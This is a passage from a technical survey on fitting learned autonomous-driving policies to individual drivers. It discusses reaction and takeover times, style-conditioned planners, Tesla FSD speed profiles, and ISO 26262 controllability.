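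Simulated emergencies could supply the data missing from the recordings, but someone has to decide how the simulated drivers respond. If the modellers use an explicit driver model, the network learns whatever reaction time they set in it. That might be acceptable for a population of typical drivers, but to match one particular person they would need a measurement of that person's reaction time, which the recordings did not provide.

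### Delaying the output by one second

If the network has no reaction time, an engineer could add one without changing the network by delaying its output for a second. The car already has a short delay because the network takes time to compute each plan. Tang and colleagues ran VAD at 3.4 plans per second on a desktop graphics card, so each plan took about 0.3 seconds.

Suppose a policy has learned to follow 24 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 9 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes as hard as the car in front, it stops with 15 metres to spare. If the delay is one second longer, it travels 39 metres before braking and needs a gap of at least 39 metres. With a gap of only 24 metres and both cars braking at 6 m/s², it hits the car in front at a relative speed of about 28 km/h.

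Adding a delay after the network doesn't change what the network has learned, so the delayed policy keeps the gap that suited its original response, whereas a careful driver with slow reactions would leave a longer one. The policy also corrects small speed differences as strongly as before, and strong corrections combined with a long delay can make the car's speed swing. A similar effect has a different cause in Arbabi and colleagues' simulator, where aggressive drivers ignore a merging car until it is in front of them and then have to brake abruptly.

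Delaying every command also impairs steering. At 30 metres per second, a steering angle that is one second old is right for a point 30 metres back, so the car enters and leaves each bend late. People with slow reactions don't drive like this, because they can see the bend coming. An engineer could avoid the problem if the network outputs a path. VAD, for example, plans three seconds ahead, so the controller could take a plan that is one second old, skip its first second and follow the rest. The car would then take bends on time and respond late only to surprises. This imitates a slow human better, but the gap would still be 24 metres.

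Imitating a slow driver is useful in a simulator, where the aim is to find out what such a driver would do. A supervised car instead has to plan for a slow driver who may need to take over. It should still brake promptly itself, but leave a gap that suits the driver's reaction time. The driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of 45 metres at this speed in case the system misses the car in front. When the system detects that car, it starts braking within 9 metres, so most of the gap is spare. Delaying the system's output would use up that spare distance without helping her when the system misses the car.

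### Putting a readable model inside the network

Some researchers have tried to restore a few readable settings by building an explicit model into a learned one. Arbabi and colleagues did this with the IDM to predict how drivers on a main road respond to a car joining from a slip road.

The network takes in three seconds of motion and estimates the five IDM parameters for a driver, within set limits such as 0.5 to 2 seconds for the desired headway. These values stay fixed while the IDM formula generates the driver's accelerations for the next five seconds. The formula runs twice at each step, once for the car ahead and once for the joining car, and the network combines the results using two attention weights, which it updates every tenth of a second. Training compares the resulting motion with the recorded motion, without using the true parameter values, and passes the error back through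 the formula to the network's weights.

The researchers trained the model on about three hours of simulated traffic with 1,500 drivers, then let it and four ordinary networks control simulated cars for 2,100 runs each.

| Model | What the network produces | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the IDM inside | IDM parameters and attention | 0.9% |
| Same design without the IDM | accelerations | 2.4% |
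| Three other networks | accelerations | 6.3% to 10.5% |

The comparison favours the hybrid because the simulated drivers followed the IDM, so the model contained the formula that had produced its training data. It would not have this advantage with real drivers. Even so, in an example with one aggressive driver, it estimated desired speed, headway and maximum braking well but was less accurate on the standstill gap and maximum acceleration, which had little influence on the motion in that scene.

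More importantly for a driver who reacts slowly, the embedded IDM still has no reaction time. An engineer could embed the version with a delay and let the network estimate that delay, but headway and delay would still be hard to tell apart in recordings of calm driving.

Wei and colleagues based their model on a theory of the driver's mind called active inference. The simulated driver holds a belief about which of 20 traffic states it is in and has preferences among those states. It chooses accelerations that it expects to bring the traffic closer to the preferred states and to reduce its uncertainty. Training fits all these parts to recordings but keeps them separate, so a person can plot them. The fitted preferences, for instance, centred on a gap of 18 metres with no difference in speed.

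This model predicted human accelerations better than the IDM did and, in the traffic it had trained on, better than two neural networks. But when it controlled a simulated car in that traffic, it collided more often than the IDM, which never did, and results varied considerably between its 15 training runs. Wei and colleagues examined one collision in detail. The model began to brake correctly, but its belief stopped changing as the car in front appeared larger, and it did not brake hard enough to stop in time. None of its 20 states covered a near-crash because the training recordings contained none.

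The researchers could see that the learned model of how traffic changes had failed, so they replaced it with a simple physical one that assumes the car in front keeps its speed. They kept the learned preferences but used a different method to search for actions. The new version had no collisions in the same scenarios, though many more of its paths were far from those the human drivers had taken. Because the search method also changed, the test does not prove that the physical model alone prevented the crashes. The test also covered only situations the original driving model had already encountered.

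In principle, this design could represent slow perception, because a belief that needs several observations before it changes would act like a reaction delay. But the beliefs fitted to the recordings followed the observations closely and with near certainty, so they showed no such delay, and the model has no separate parameter for one.

Both hybrids give up some of the freedom that makes learned policies attractive. The first can produce only behaviour that the IDM formula can express, and the second, once repaired, became safer but less like real drivers. Both also take measured distances and speeds as input and control only acceleration. An end-to-end policy that turns camera images into a path would need comparable readable parts for steering, junctions and pedestrians, each with its own assumptions about how people drive.

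## Methods for adapting a learned policy to one driver

Researchers who adapt an end-to-end policy to one driver mostly add an input that describes the driver, retrain the last part of the network on the driver's own trips, or restrict the plan after the network has produced it. All of these methods can change how a car drives. It is harder to show that the car then drives like that particular driver, and some drivers would not want it to drive as they do.

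### Labels for driving style

The simplest input is a label. *StyleDrive*, by Hao, Jing and colleagues, labelled nearly 30,000 short scenes of real driving in Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. A set of rules assigned each scene one label based on the car's motion, so that a sudden lane change with little room behind counted as aggressive. A model that interprets video assigned a second label. The final label was aggressive if either label was aggressive, conservative only if both were conservative, and normal otherwise. About 80 per cent of the scenes were labelled normal and only 5.5 per cent conservative.

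The researchers then trained versions of four existing planners with the label as an extra input, in most cases to the part that generates the path. They tested them in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, so other road users did not respond to the car. The score, out of 100, combined collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. With the label, the DiffusionDrive planner rose from 79.3 to 84.1, two others gained about 2 and 3 points, and the fourth, which does not perceive its surroundings, got worse.

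Hao and colleagues also tested DiffusionDrive with the same label in every scene, whatever the human driver had done. It scored 83.0 with "aggressive", 83.5 with "normal" and 83.9 with "conservative", so the correct label added about one point at most. Most of the improvement over the original planner remained, which suggests that the content of the label contributed little to the gain. The label did change the driving, since the car scored better on time to collision and worse on progress with the "conservative" label.

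Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. The benchmark adjusts the acceptable value to the labelled driving style, on the grounds that drivers differ in how much risk they tolerate. A good score therefore means that the car left as much time as a driver of that type would accept, which may be less than the person at the wheel needs to react.

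The larger problem in fitting a car to one person is that the label describes a scene rather than a driver. The same driver may merge aggressively and then wait patiently at a crossing, and the dataset does not record who was driving, as Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving Like Yourself*. The label also comes from the recorded driving, so it probably hints at the path the planner has to match. In a customer's car, the label would have to be chosen before the drive, and Hao and colleagues concede that inferring it from a user's profile is still an unsolved problem. When they tried more than three levels, the labels often became ambiguous or overlapped.

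### A few learned numbers for each driver

*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) replaced the label with three numbers learned separately for each driver. Thirty people each drove for ten minutes on a two-lane carriageway with light traffic, in a simulator that moves like a car. A network learned to use the traffic and a driver's three numbers to predict the speed they would choose, the gap they would leave and when they would change lanes.

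To add each of 24 more drivers, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted only the three numbers until the predictions matched that person's driving. Because the weights stay the same, adding a driver cannot erase what the network learned from earlier ones. Conventional controllers then carried out the predicted speed, gap and lane changes, with safety limits on the gap. MAVERIC starts from measured speeds and distances, so it is not an end-to-end policy, but a network that plans from camera images could take a similar set of numbers as an input.

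The three numbers have no individual meaning, so the researchers looked for a direction among them that corresponded to aggressive driving. Each participant had filled in a questionnaire about aggressive driving, scored from 11 to 55, and part of the network learned to predict this score from the three numbers. Shifting the numbers until the predicted score rose or fell by 15 points gave a more aggressive or more cautious version of the same driver. Along this direction, the participants' average speeds ran from about 55 to 79 mph. Their smallest gap to the car in front was not significantly related to the direction, perhaps because a driver in a hurry can overtake in light traffic instead of following closely.

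The 24 participants then experienced four versions of the car: one that copied their own driving, an aggressive one, a cautious one, and one that changed other features. The copy matched their speed with 94 per cent accuracy and their time headway with 80 per cent. Even so, more than a fifth preferred the aggressive version and more than a quarter preferred the cautious one. Fifteen of the 24 rated the copy as no more competent than the cautious version.

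Conscientious people tended to prefer caution, and self-described fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version more highly. The second result contradicts earlier studies, in which aggressive drivers wanted a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and many correlations, some could be due to chance. They also cite an experiment by Basu and colleagues in which people wanted a car that drove the way they thought they drove, which often differed from how they actually drove. A recording of someone's driving is therefore an unreliable guide to what that person wants from a car.

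### Instructions in ordinary language

Alternatively, a driver can state a preference directly, such as "keep further back", and a large language model can turn it into something the driving system can use. Cui and colleagues tested one such system, Talk2Drive, in field experiments in 2024. Dong and colleagues describe another, PADriver, which combines a stream of camera frames with a written prompt about the person's preferences.

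Describing a driving style in words lets people ask for one they have never driven, which suits the participants who did not want a copy of their own driving. It also requires no recordings of the driver. But Hao and colleagues note that these methods still depend on the older modular design and often on hand-made features. In such a system, the words may only determine the settings of a conventional planner.

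If a learned policy takes the words directly as input, they may affect its driving as little as the written reasons for braking or turning in the previous section. Training can strengthen the link between words and driving, but only if the training data contains driving that matches the words.

Words are also imprecise. At 30 metres per second, a driver who asks for "a bit more room" might want 5 extra metres or 20, which would add about 0.2 or 0.7 seconds of headway. Dong and colleagues argue that language alone cannot express such fine differences in control. Tian and Shi add in *PEDRA* that a large language model takes time to respond and is hard to verify. A driver could mention slow reactions in an instruction, but few people know their own reaction time, and "I react slowly" does not specify how many metres the planner should leave.

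### A personal margin around the car

Tian and Shi instead leave the planner's weights alone and surround the car with a margin that has separate distances for the front, back, left and right. A separate network uses 5 to 15 minutes of a person's driving in a simulator to estimate these distances. It processes the driving in windows of roughly 2, 10 and 40 seconds to capture both quick responses and lasting habits. The margin then widens on any side where another calculation finds a higher risk.

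When another vehicle enters the margin, the system mixes the planner's command for steering and acceleration with a more cautious one:

- final command = (1 − λ) × planner's command + λ × cautious command

The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the threat. The experiments used Transfuser++, an end-to-end network, as the planner without retraining it.

Tian and Shi compare three driver profiles called High-RT, Moderate-RT and Low-RT. "RT" stands for risk tolerance, not reaction time, and either the High-RT or the Low-RT driver could have quick or slow reactions. Tian and Shi chose three sets of recordings that differed as much as possible in features such as acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and exposure to risk. The High-RT driver spent 33 per cent of the time in high-risk situations, and the Low-RT driver 24 per cent.

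On 220 accident-prone simulated routes, Transfuser++ alone had 0.38 collisions per route. The margin reduced this to 0.32 with the High-RT profile and 0.26 with the Low-RT profile. On 44 routes selected because the unmodified planner kept colliding on them, the car collided on 85 per cent with the High-RT profile and 53 per cent with the Low-RT profile. With a rival method, which used a learned description of the driver to adjust only the throttle and brakes, it collided on 81 per cent.

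Tian and Shi treat the High-RT result as a sign that the method faithfully reproduces a bold driver. This is reasonable given their aim, but the same method would have avoided many of the collisions if it had reproduced a more cautious driver's habits.

The paper measures fidelity by cosine similarity, which compares only the proportions of the four distances. For the Moderate-RT profile, the score rose from 0.72 without the margin to 0.87 after 15 minutes of data. A high score does not show that the car keeps the driver's usual gap. If a driver keeps 20 metres in front, 10 behind and 1 on each side, doubling all four distances still gives a perfect score of 1. The comfort results also need checking, because the paper gives two different jerk values, 58.9 and 46.8, for what appears to be the same profile on the same 220 routes.

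### Retraining on a driver's own trips

Dong and colleagues tested the most direct approach, fine-tuning the policy on recordings of one person. For their benchmark, Person2Drive, 50 people drove in CARLA, an open-source simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove the same four routes of about one kilometre, two of them eight times and the other two twice. This produced 55 hours of driving, or a little over an hour per person. The repeated drives show how much one driver varies on the same road, which is needed to judge whether a difference between two drivers is large.

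One group of researchers started with DiffusionDrive, a planner trained on other data. They summarised driving style in ten measurements, chosen because drivers differed most on them, and trained a small network to estimate these from a path and a map of the scene. They then fine-tuned the planner so that its paths would give the same ten values as the driver's.

This fine-tuning changed only the trajectory head, the last part of the network, which generates the path. The parts that interpret the scene kept their weights, which should limit catastrophic forgetting. But the altered head generates every path, so each personal version would need retesting.

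To measure the result, Dong and colleagues compared two sets of driving, *X* and *Y*, with a function *k* that is close to 1 for two similar pieces of driving and close to 0 for two very different ones:

- *M*² = average *k* within *X* + average *k* within *Y* − 2 × average *k* between *X* and *Y*
- similarity = 1 / (1 + *M*)

If the two sets are identical, *M* is 0 and the similarity is 1. With the usual form of this function, *M* cannot exceed √2, so the similarity cannot fall below about 0.41. A value of 0.68 therefore does not mean that two drivers are 68 per cent alike. It makes sense only next to other values on the same scale:

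| What the researchers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One driver's trips with each other | 0.941 |
| Different drivers' trips | 0.681 |
| Original planner with the driver | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuned planner with the driver | 0.680 |

Fine-tuning on a driver's own trips raised the planner's similarity to that driver by 0.015, about 5 per cent of the 0.276 needed to resemble the driver as closely as the driver's own trips resemble each other. After fine-tuning, the car resembled the driver about as much as another participant would.

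All four values come from the same formula, but the first two compare humans with humans and the last two compare a planner with a human. A planner may score lower because it differs from every human in ways unrelated to style, such as how smoothly it moves. The value also depends on the exact form of *k* and on how much driving is in each set. The 5 per cent is therefore a rough figure, but a modest correction would not close the gap between 0.680 and 0.941. A separate comparison in the paper gives 0.706 for the same method, without explaining the difference, and even that would raise the 5 per cent to only about 15 per cent.

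Similarity rose only slightly, but it rose for 84 per cent of drivers on one route and 76 per cent on the other, and the statistical tests indicate that this was unlikely to be chance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded paths alone reached a similarity of 0.676, so the ten style measurements added only 0.004.

Fine-tuning the planner on all the aggressive, all the normal or all the conservative drivers reduced its similarity to the individual driver to between 0.613 and 0.617, below that of the unadapted planner. This is evidence against using three coarse groups as substitutes for individuals, even if the groups are useful for offering customers a choice.

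Dong and colleagues also compared the personal planners with each other in the same scenes. The similarities were 0.638 on one route and 0.672 on the other, and the researchers conclude that each planner had learned something specific to its driver. But the planners differed from one another at least as much as the human drivers did, and fine-tuning moved them only slightly closer to their own drivers. Some of the variation between planners could come from randomness in training, which could be measured by fine-tuning twice on the same driver's trips and comparing the two planners.

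In a preference study of fifty people, 76 per cent preferred the personalised planner on the first route and 72 per cent on the second. Dong and colleagues take this as support for their similarity measure. But the size of the preference is surprising, because similarity on the first route had risen only from 0.641 to 0.647.

Participants may have preferred the fine-tuned planner because it drove better, whether or not it drove like them. On the Person2Drive routes, its driving score rose from 58.2 to 70.1 after fine-tuning, though its success rate fell from 98.9 to 98.4 per cent. In a clearer test, each participant would choose between a planner fine-tuned on their own trips and one fine-tuned on a stranger's.

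On the harder routes of an existing benchmark, Bench2Drive, the driving score rose from 54.9 to 55.7 and the success rate from 13.3 to 15.5 per cent, so fine-tuning did no visible harm there. But a planner that fails about 85 per cent of difficult routes has little ability to lose, so this is weak evidence of how fine-tuning would affect a good planner.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla has put a version of style labels into customers' cars. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system built on an end-to-end network. Earlier versions let the driver set a maximum speed. Version 14, released in 2025, replaced this with five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy, and owners are confused* (2026), the profile determines how fast the car drives and how often it overtakes and changes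 lanes. On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that tends to make things worse. He wrote that Tesla was working on learning users' implied preferences instead.

In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid quotes Phil Duan, a Tesla engineer, who regards a set speed as a leftover from cruise control, where the driver picks a number and the car tries to match it. Duan thinks that with FSD, the driver should choose a destination and a style, and the car should find the appropriate speed. He counts almost any other input from the driver as an error.

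There is a good case for using a profile instead of a single speed setting. The right speed changes with traffic, rain and bends, so a fixed number is soon wrong, and a driver who keeps correcting it has less attention for the road. Speed also has to match other choices, such as when to overtake. If a network has learned to overtake at 70 mph and the driver caps it at 62, the car may pull out and then take far too long to pass. The settings of the explicit driver models were linked in a similar way. With a profile, training can set speed and the related choices together.

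But Duan's argument is mainly about a target speed, and a car with a maximum speed can still slow down for rain or a bend. When Magid tested version 14.1.4, only Sloth stayed within the speed limit. Standard drove past a school at 30 mph while the car's screen showed a limit of 20, although no children were there, and it cruised at about 70 in a 65 mph zone. No setting let a driver keep Standard's way of changing lanes and stay within the limit.

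A software update can also change how the car drives under a given profile. Teslarati reports complaints that the Standard profile had become too fast, and one case in which a car using Mad Max drove at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone with the road ahead clear.

Owners' strongest objection is that they are still liable for the speed. Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver protested that the system had been driving. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* quotes the police as replying that the driver remains legally responsible whatever assistance is switched on. One owner told Elluswamy that Tesla should accept liability for speeding tickets if it would not bring the control back. Drivers can always brake or pick a slower profile, as Tesla could reply, but those who do so repeatedly are manually applying a limit that the old control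 would have stored.

Learning preferences from such corrections is difficult too. A driver may brake because they think the speed is illegal, find it unpleasant or have seen a hazard. Version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving asked drivers after each takeover whether the reason was parking, navigation, something critical or something else, with no separate option for speed. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the question irritated many owners so much that they pressed "Critical" every time, and that version 15 no longer asks it. Without an answer, Tesla has to infer the reason from the recording.

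Version 15 began to reach early-access customers in November 2026 and keeps the profiles. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in each profile and in school zones. The car can now slow down for speed cameras, and if the driver cancels this twice at the same camera, the car stops slowing there. According to the notes, driver monitoring is also less strict in the faster profiles. Drivers who choose a faster profile therefore get weaker attention checks, although a faster car travels further while its driver reacts.

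In Europe, drivers can still set how far above the speed limit the car may go, but within a narrower range. Lautier (2026) reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that an update cut the highest setting from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The setting also returns to zero for each trip. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, confirmed its approval of the change on 3 November 2026, according to Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026).

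The European software is a release of version 14, so Tesla evidently can combine a driver-set allowance with this generation of the system. However, the allowance depends on the car reading the speed limit correctly. Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reports on a study in which the system misidentified road signs and exceeded speed limits.

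### Style or capability

All these methods adjust driving style. None of the papers on StyleDrive, MAVERIC, PEDRA or Person2Drive lists a measured reaction time as an input, and Tesla's profiles offer a choice of speed and manoeuvres. A spoken instruction could describe the driver's reactions but would not measure them.

Some of the recordings contain traces of a driver's capability, but the training does not separate these from habit. Tian and Shi chose their shortest window, of one to two seconds, partly to capture drivers' braking reactions. In Dong and colleagues' data, time to collision was one of the measurements that differed most between drivers on motorways, and a driver who reacts slowly may well let it become short.

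Copying such traces could do harm. If a driver's time to collision often becomes short because she brakes late, fine-tuning on her trips would reward the planner for braking late too.

Two of the methods, MAVERIC and PEDRA, produce distances in metres, so an engineer could use a measured reaction time to limit them. The driver's reaction time and speed would set a minimum for MAVERIC's following gap or PEDRA's front margin, whatever gap the driver prefers. A reaction time has no obvious place in a style label or a retrained trajectory head. To use one there, someone would first have to decide how the car should drive for each person, and then produce training examples to match.

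## Fitting the car's behaviour to what its driver can take over

In supervised driving the human is the backup, so a car adapted to its driver should avoid situations where that driver could not take over safely, even if the network would probably handle them.

### Two drivers and one obstacle

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle that the network has missed, and the need to act becomes visible 110 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, so the driver has 35 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which to react. A driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds stops with 11 metres to spare. One who needs 1.8 seconds travels 54 metres first and has only 56 left:

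- impact speed = √(30² − 2 × 6 × 56) ≈ 15 metres per second (54 km/h)

For any driver, a rescue by braking is possible only if

- speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance at which the need to act becomes visible

The slower driver meets this condition at about 27 metres per second (97 km/h), so the car would have to slow by only about 10 km/h. If it kept its speed, she would need to see the problem from 129 metres away.

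Braking skill can matter as much as reaction time. A driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds but brakes at only 4 m/s² also hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Stopping at that rate takes 112.5 metres, so the driver would hit the obstacle even with an instant reaction. A car adapted only to its driver's reaction time, and not to how hard they brake, could still leave too little room.

### Measured takeover times

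*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers resume control. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent. One meta-analysis it cites collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

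Those figures are group averages, so individuals must differ even more. Liang and colleagues add that the times are typically skewed, with a considerable minority of drivers taking much longer than the average. Real cars can give different results from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported for four manufacturers.

Drivers in the meta-analysis's Level 2 experiments took 2.14 seconds on average. A driver who took that long in the example above would hit the obstacle at about 19 metres per second.

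Distraction clearly slows drivers when it occupies their hands. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, while a visual task without a handheld device added 0.29. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with nothing else to do put their hands on the wheel in about 1.3 seconds, while those doing something else took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. Getting the car back to a safe position took about 4.2 seconds without another activity and at least half a second longer with one. However, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* reports no significant effect of the type of activity on reaction time, perhaps because people in an unfamiliar simulator stay alert whatever they are doing.

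Age is a poor guide to how quickly a driver will take over, so a manufacturer could not use it alone to set a sensible margin. The meta-analysis found no clear effect of age in six experiments that compared younger and older groups, including one with average ages of 20 and 70. Older people process information more slowly, but they may compensate by driving cautiously and taking over promptly even when they could wait. Some other experiments have found that older drivers were slower, and others that middle-aged drivers were.

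More specific abilities may better predict whether a driver takes over successfully. *Highly automated driving*, a study of collisions during takeovers, identifies working memory as the main determinant of success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience, none of which would be captured by measuring reaction time alone.

The same driver's takeover time also changes with the situation. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 1.35 seconds slower when they had a lot of time available than when they had little. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. A car that recorded only routine takeovers would therefore measure how quickly its driver chooses to respond, when she may be able to respond much faster.

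A driver can take over quickly but badly, by braking or steering violently. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automatic steering breaks the usual link between where drivers look and how their hands move. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

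The effect of time spent supervising is harder to quantify. The meta-analysis left it out because experiments often did not report it. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* concludes from earlier research that long periods of supervision drastically reduce people's ability to take back control, largely because they lose track of the traffic and what the car is doing.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) studied 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes of supervising, drivers met a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which came into view when the vehicle ahead left the lane. Victor and colleagues report that 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to pay attention. A further analysis of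 these drivers found that requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference, and that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed.

The crashes show that a driver can see an object and still fail to act, apparently because she expects the car to deal with it. A reaction time measured in a laboratory, where people are waiting for a signal, would greatly overstate how well such a driver responds in a car she trusts. Because everyone supervised for the same time, the crashes do not show how the effect of 30 minutes of supervision differs from that of five.

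Some cars request a takeover too late for any driver to respond in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles and found that they requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds ahead when they were leaving their lane. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took 0.69 seconds on average.

### What driver monitoring measures

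Driver monitoring measures the driver's attention. According to Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, the company's monitoring network predicts where the driver is looking from inputs such as eye gaze and head posture. That prediction doesn't show how soon the driver would brake, how precisely they would steer, or whether they understand what they see. A gaze camera would presumably have classed the 21 drivers who crashed on the test track as attentive.

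Monitoring can still help predict a slow takeover. Liang and colleagues rate physical readiness and visual attention among the best-validated predictors of takeover time, and a camera can detect a phone in the driver's hand. But this only indicates that she will probably be slower than usual just then. To convert this into a distance in metres, the car would also need a measure of her usual takeover time.

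*Adaptive automation* describes two opposite ways to use a gaze signal. The person can drive, with the automation stepping in when they look away, or the automation can drive and make a distracted person take over. The industry has roughly followed the second approach, which sounds unsafe, as the paper acknowledges. It may restore attention in the long run, but it gives the driver control when they are least ready for it.

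### Controllability

ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, grades each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and controllability. Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Hazards in class C0 are controllable in general. In C1, at least 99 per cent of drivers can usually avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90 per cent, and in C3 fewer than 90 per cent.

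The three grades together set an integrity level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the system. For a hazard with the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to level D, C2 to C and C1 to B.

The class can depend heavily on details of the failure. Suppose drivers' reaction times have a median of 1.2 seconds and a long upper tail, with about two-thirds between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds. Suppose also that all the drivers travel at 30 m/s and brake at 6 m/s².

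| Distance at which the need to act becomes visible | Time left to react | Drivers who stop in time | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 1.2 s | 46% | C3 |
| 129 m | 1.8 s | 91% | C2 |
| 150 m | 2.5 s | 99% | C1 |

A difference of 40 metres moves the same hazard from the worst of these classes to the best. With a conventional steering assistant, engineers can list the faults, such as a motor that pulls to one side with a known maximum force, and test each one with a group of drivers. A learned policy might miss an object, brake for no reason or plan a path between two lanes. Nobody can tell from its weights when it will make such an error, or how much warning its behaviour will give, so the first column of the table is unknown.

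The policy's record affects the other columns too, because drivers who trust a system that rarely fails may respond late or not at all when it does. On the test track, about 72 per cent of the 76 drivers avoided that kind of crash, which would put the hazard in C3, although the experiment was not designed to assign a class. An update that halves a policy's errors could make drivers less able to handle those that remain.

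Trials with drivers also become expensive because they need many participants. If all 20 drivers in a trial avoid a crash, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of similar drivers would. Showing at the same confidence that at least 90 per cent would takes 29 drivers, all of whom must avoid a crash, and 99 per cent takes 299. These numbers are for one type of failure in one situation, and a learned policy may fail in many ways and in many situations.

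A manufacturer can avoid the estimate by assuming C3. This is cautious, but it gives almost no credit for the human backup, so the system has to meet stricter requirements, and it is hard to demonstrate that an opaque network meets them. ISO 26262 also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, which excludes a network that runs exactly as designed and still misreads a scene. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, and it too considers whether people can control the outcome.

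Controllability describes a population of drivers, which is its main limitation for fitting a car to one person. Up to 10 per cent of drivers may be unable to handle a C2 hazard, and a driver with slow reactions may be among them every time. The standard also assumes that the driver is fit to drive and not, for example, tired.

### Systems that adapt to the person

Liang and colleagues propose adjusting how early the car asks for help:

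- time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Researchers often use a fixed time budget of 7 seconds for a takeover, but recommendations range from 5 to 15. In the studies from which Liang and colleagues could calculate both parts of the budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6. With that buffer, a driver predicted to need 4 seconds would get a request 10 seconds ahead, and one predicted to need 2 would get it 8 seconds ahead. Liang and colleagues suspect that slower drivers also need a longer buffer, though few studies have tested this. If a request comes much too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

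This would suit Level 3, where the car often detects that it is approaching its limits. It does not help when the network misses an obstacle, because an undetected obstacle cannot trigger a takeover request.

Personalised warnings are another approach. Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Warning Errors in Driver Support with Personalized Risk Maps*, estimate how defensive or confident a driver is. Their program calculates what an extremely defensive driver and an extremely confident one would do in the same traffic, then finds where the real driver's acceleration lies between them. In its simplest form, on a scale from 0 for confident to 1 for defensive, the calculation is:

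- risk factor = (actual − confident acceleration) / (defensive − confident acceleration)

If the defensive driver would brake at 2 m/s², the confident one would accelerate at 1 m/s², and the real driver brakes at 1 m/s², the factor is 0.67. A higher factor makes the system treat the future movements of other cars as less certain, so it warns more readily. In simulations, adjusting the warnings this way reduced both missed and unwanted warnings, but the drivers were also simulated, and the researchers had set their types.

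The follow-up, *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* by Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), multiplies the calculated risk by a factor for driving style, which is 10 for a defensive driver and 0.1 for a confident one. Puphal and colleagues assume that confident drivers are good at predicting what other vehicles will do, but some drivers follow closely out of habit and react slowly. These drivers would get the weakest warnings even though they need the earliest ones.

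The follow-up also models three mistakes more closely related to a driver's capability: overlooking a vehicle, misjudging its speed and misreading what it is about to do. In simulations of six kinds of situation, including a motorcyclist changing lanes, the combined system warned earlier and with fewer errors than one that did not account for the driver. But the follow-up assumes that another system detects the mistakes, and detecting them in a real driver is probably the harder problem.

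Another research system uses a network trained on many drivers to infer a person's impulsivity and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a response) from their recent driving. In a motion simulator, the system used these estimates to decide when to switch on an interface meant to slow drivers down at yellow lights. The same traits may affect other driving tasks differently. The *Highly automated driving* study found that greater inhibitory control predicted a higher risk of collision during takeovers, so the restraint that helps at a yellow light might delay a necessary swerve.

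Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, came closer to a learned policy that accounts for the driver. Their network advises a human driver what speed to keep to reduce stop-and-go traffic. Earlier versions were designed for drivers who follow advice exactly, although they held each recommendation constant for a while to give people time to respond. Hasan and colleagues trained theirs in simulation with drivers who follow advice imperfectly. A second network infers a trait from how a person drives, and the advice depends on that trait.

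The new policies improved on earlier ones by up to 20 per cent in simulation and up to 40 per cent with 16 people in a driving simulator, on a measure that combined speed and steadiness of speed. The adjustment is inside a trained policy, but that policy only gives advice and is meant to smooth traffic. The trait has no stated value in seconds.

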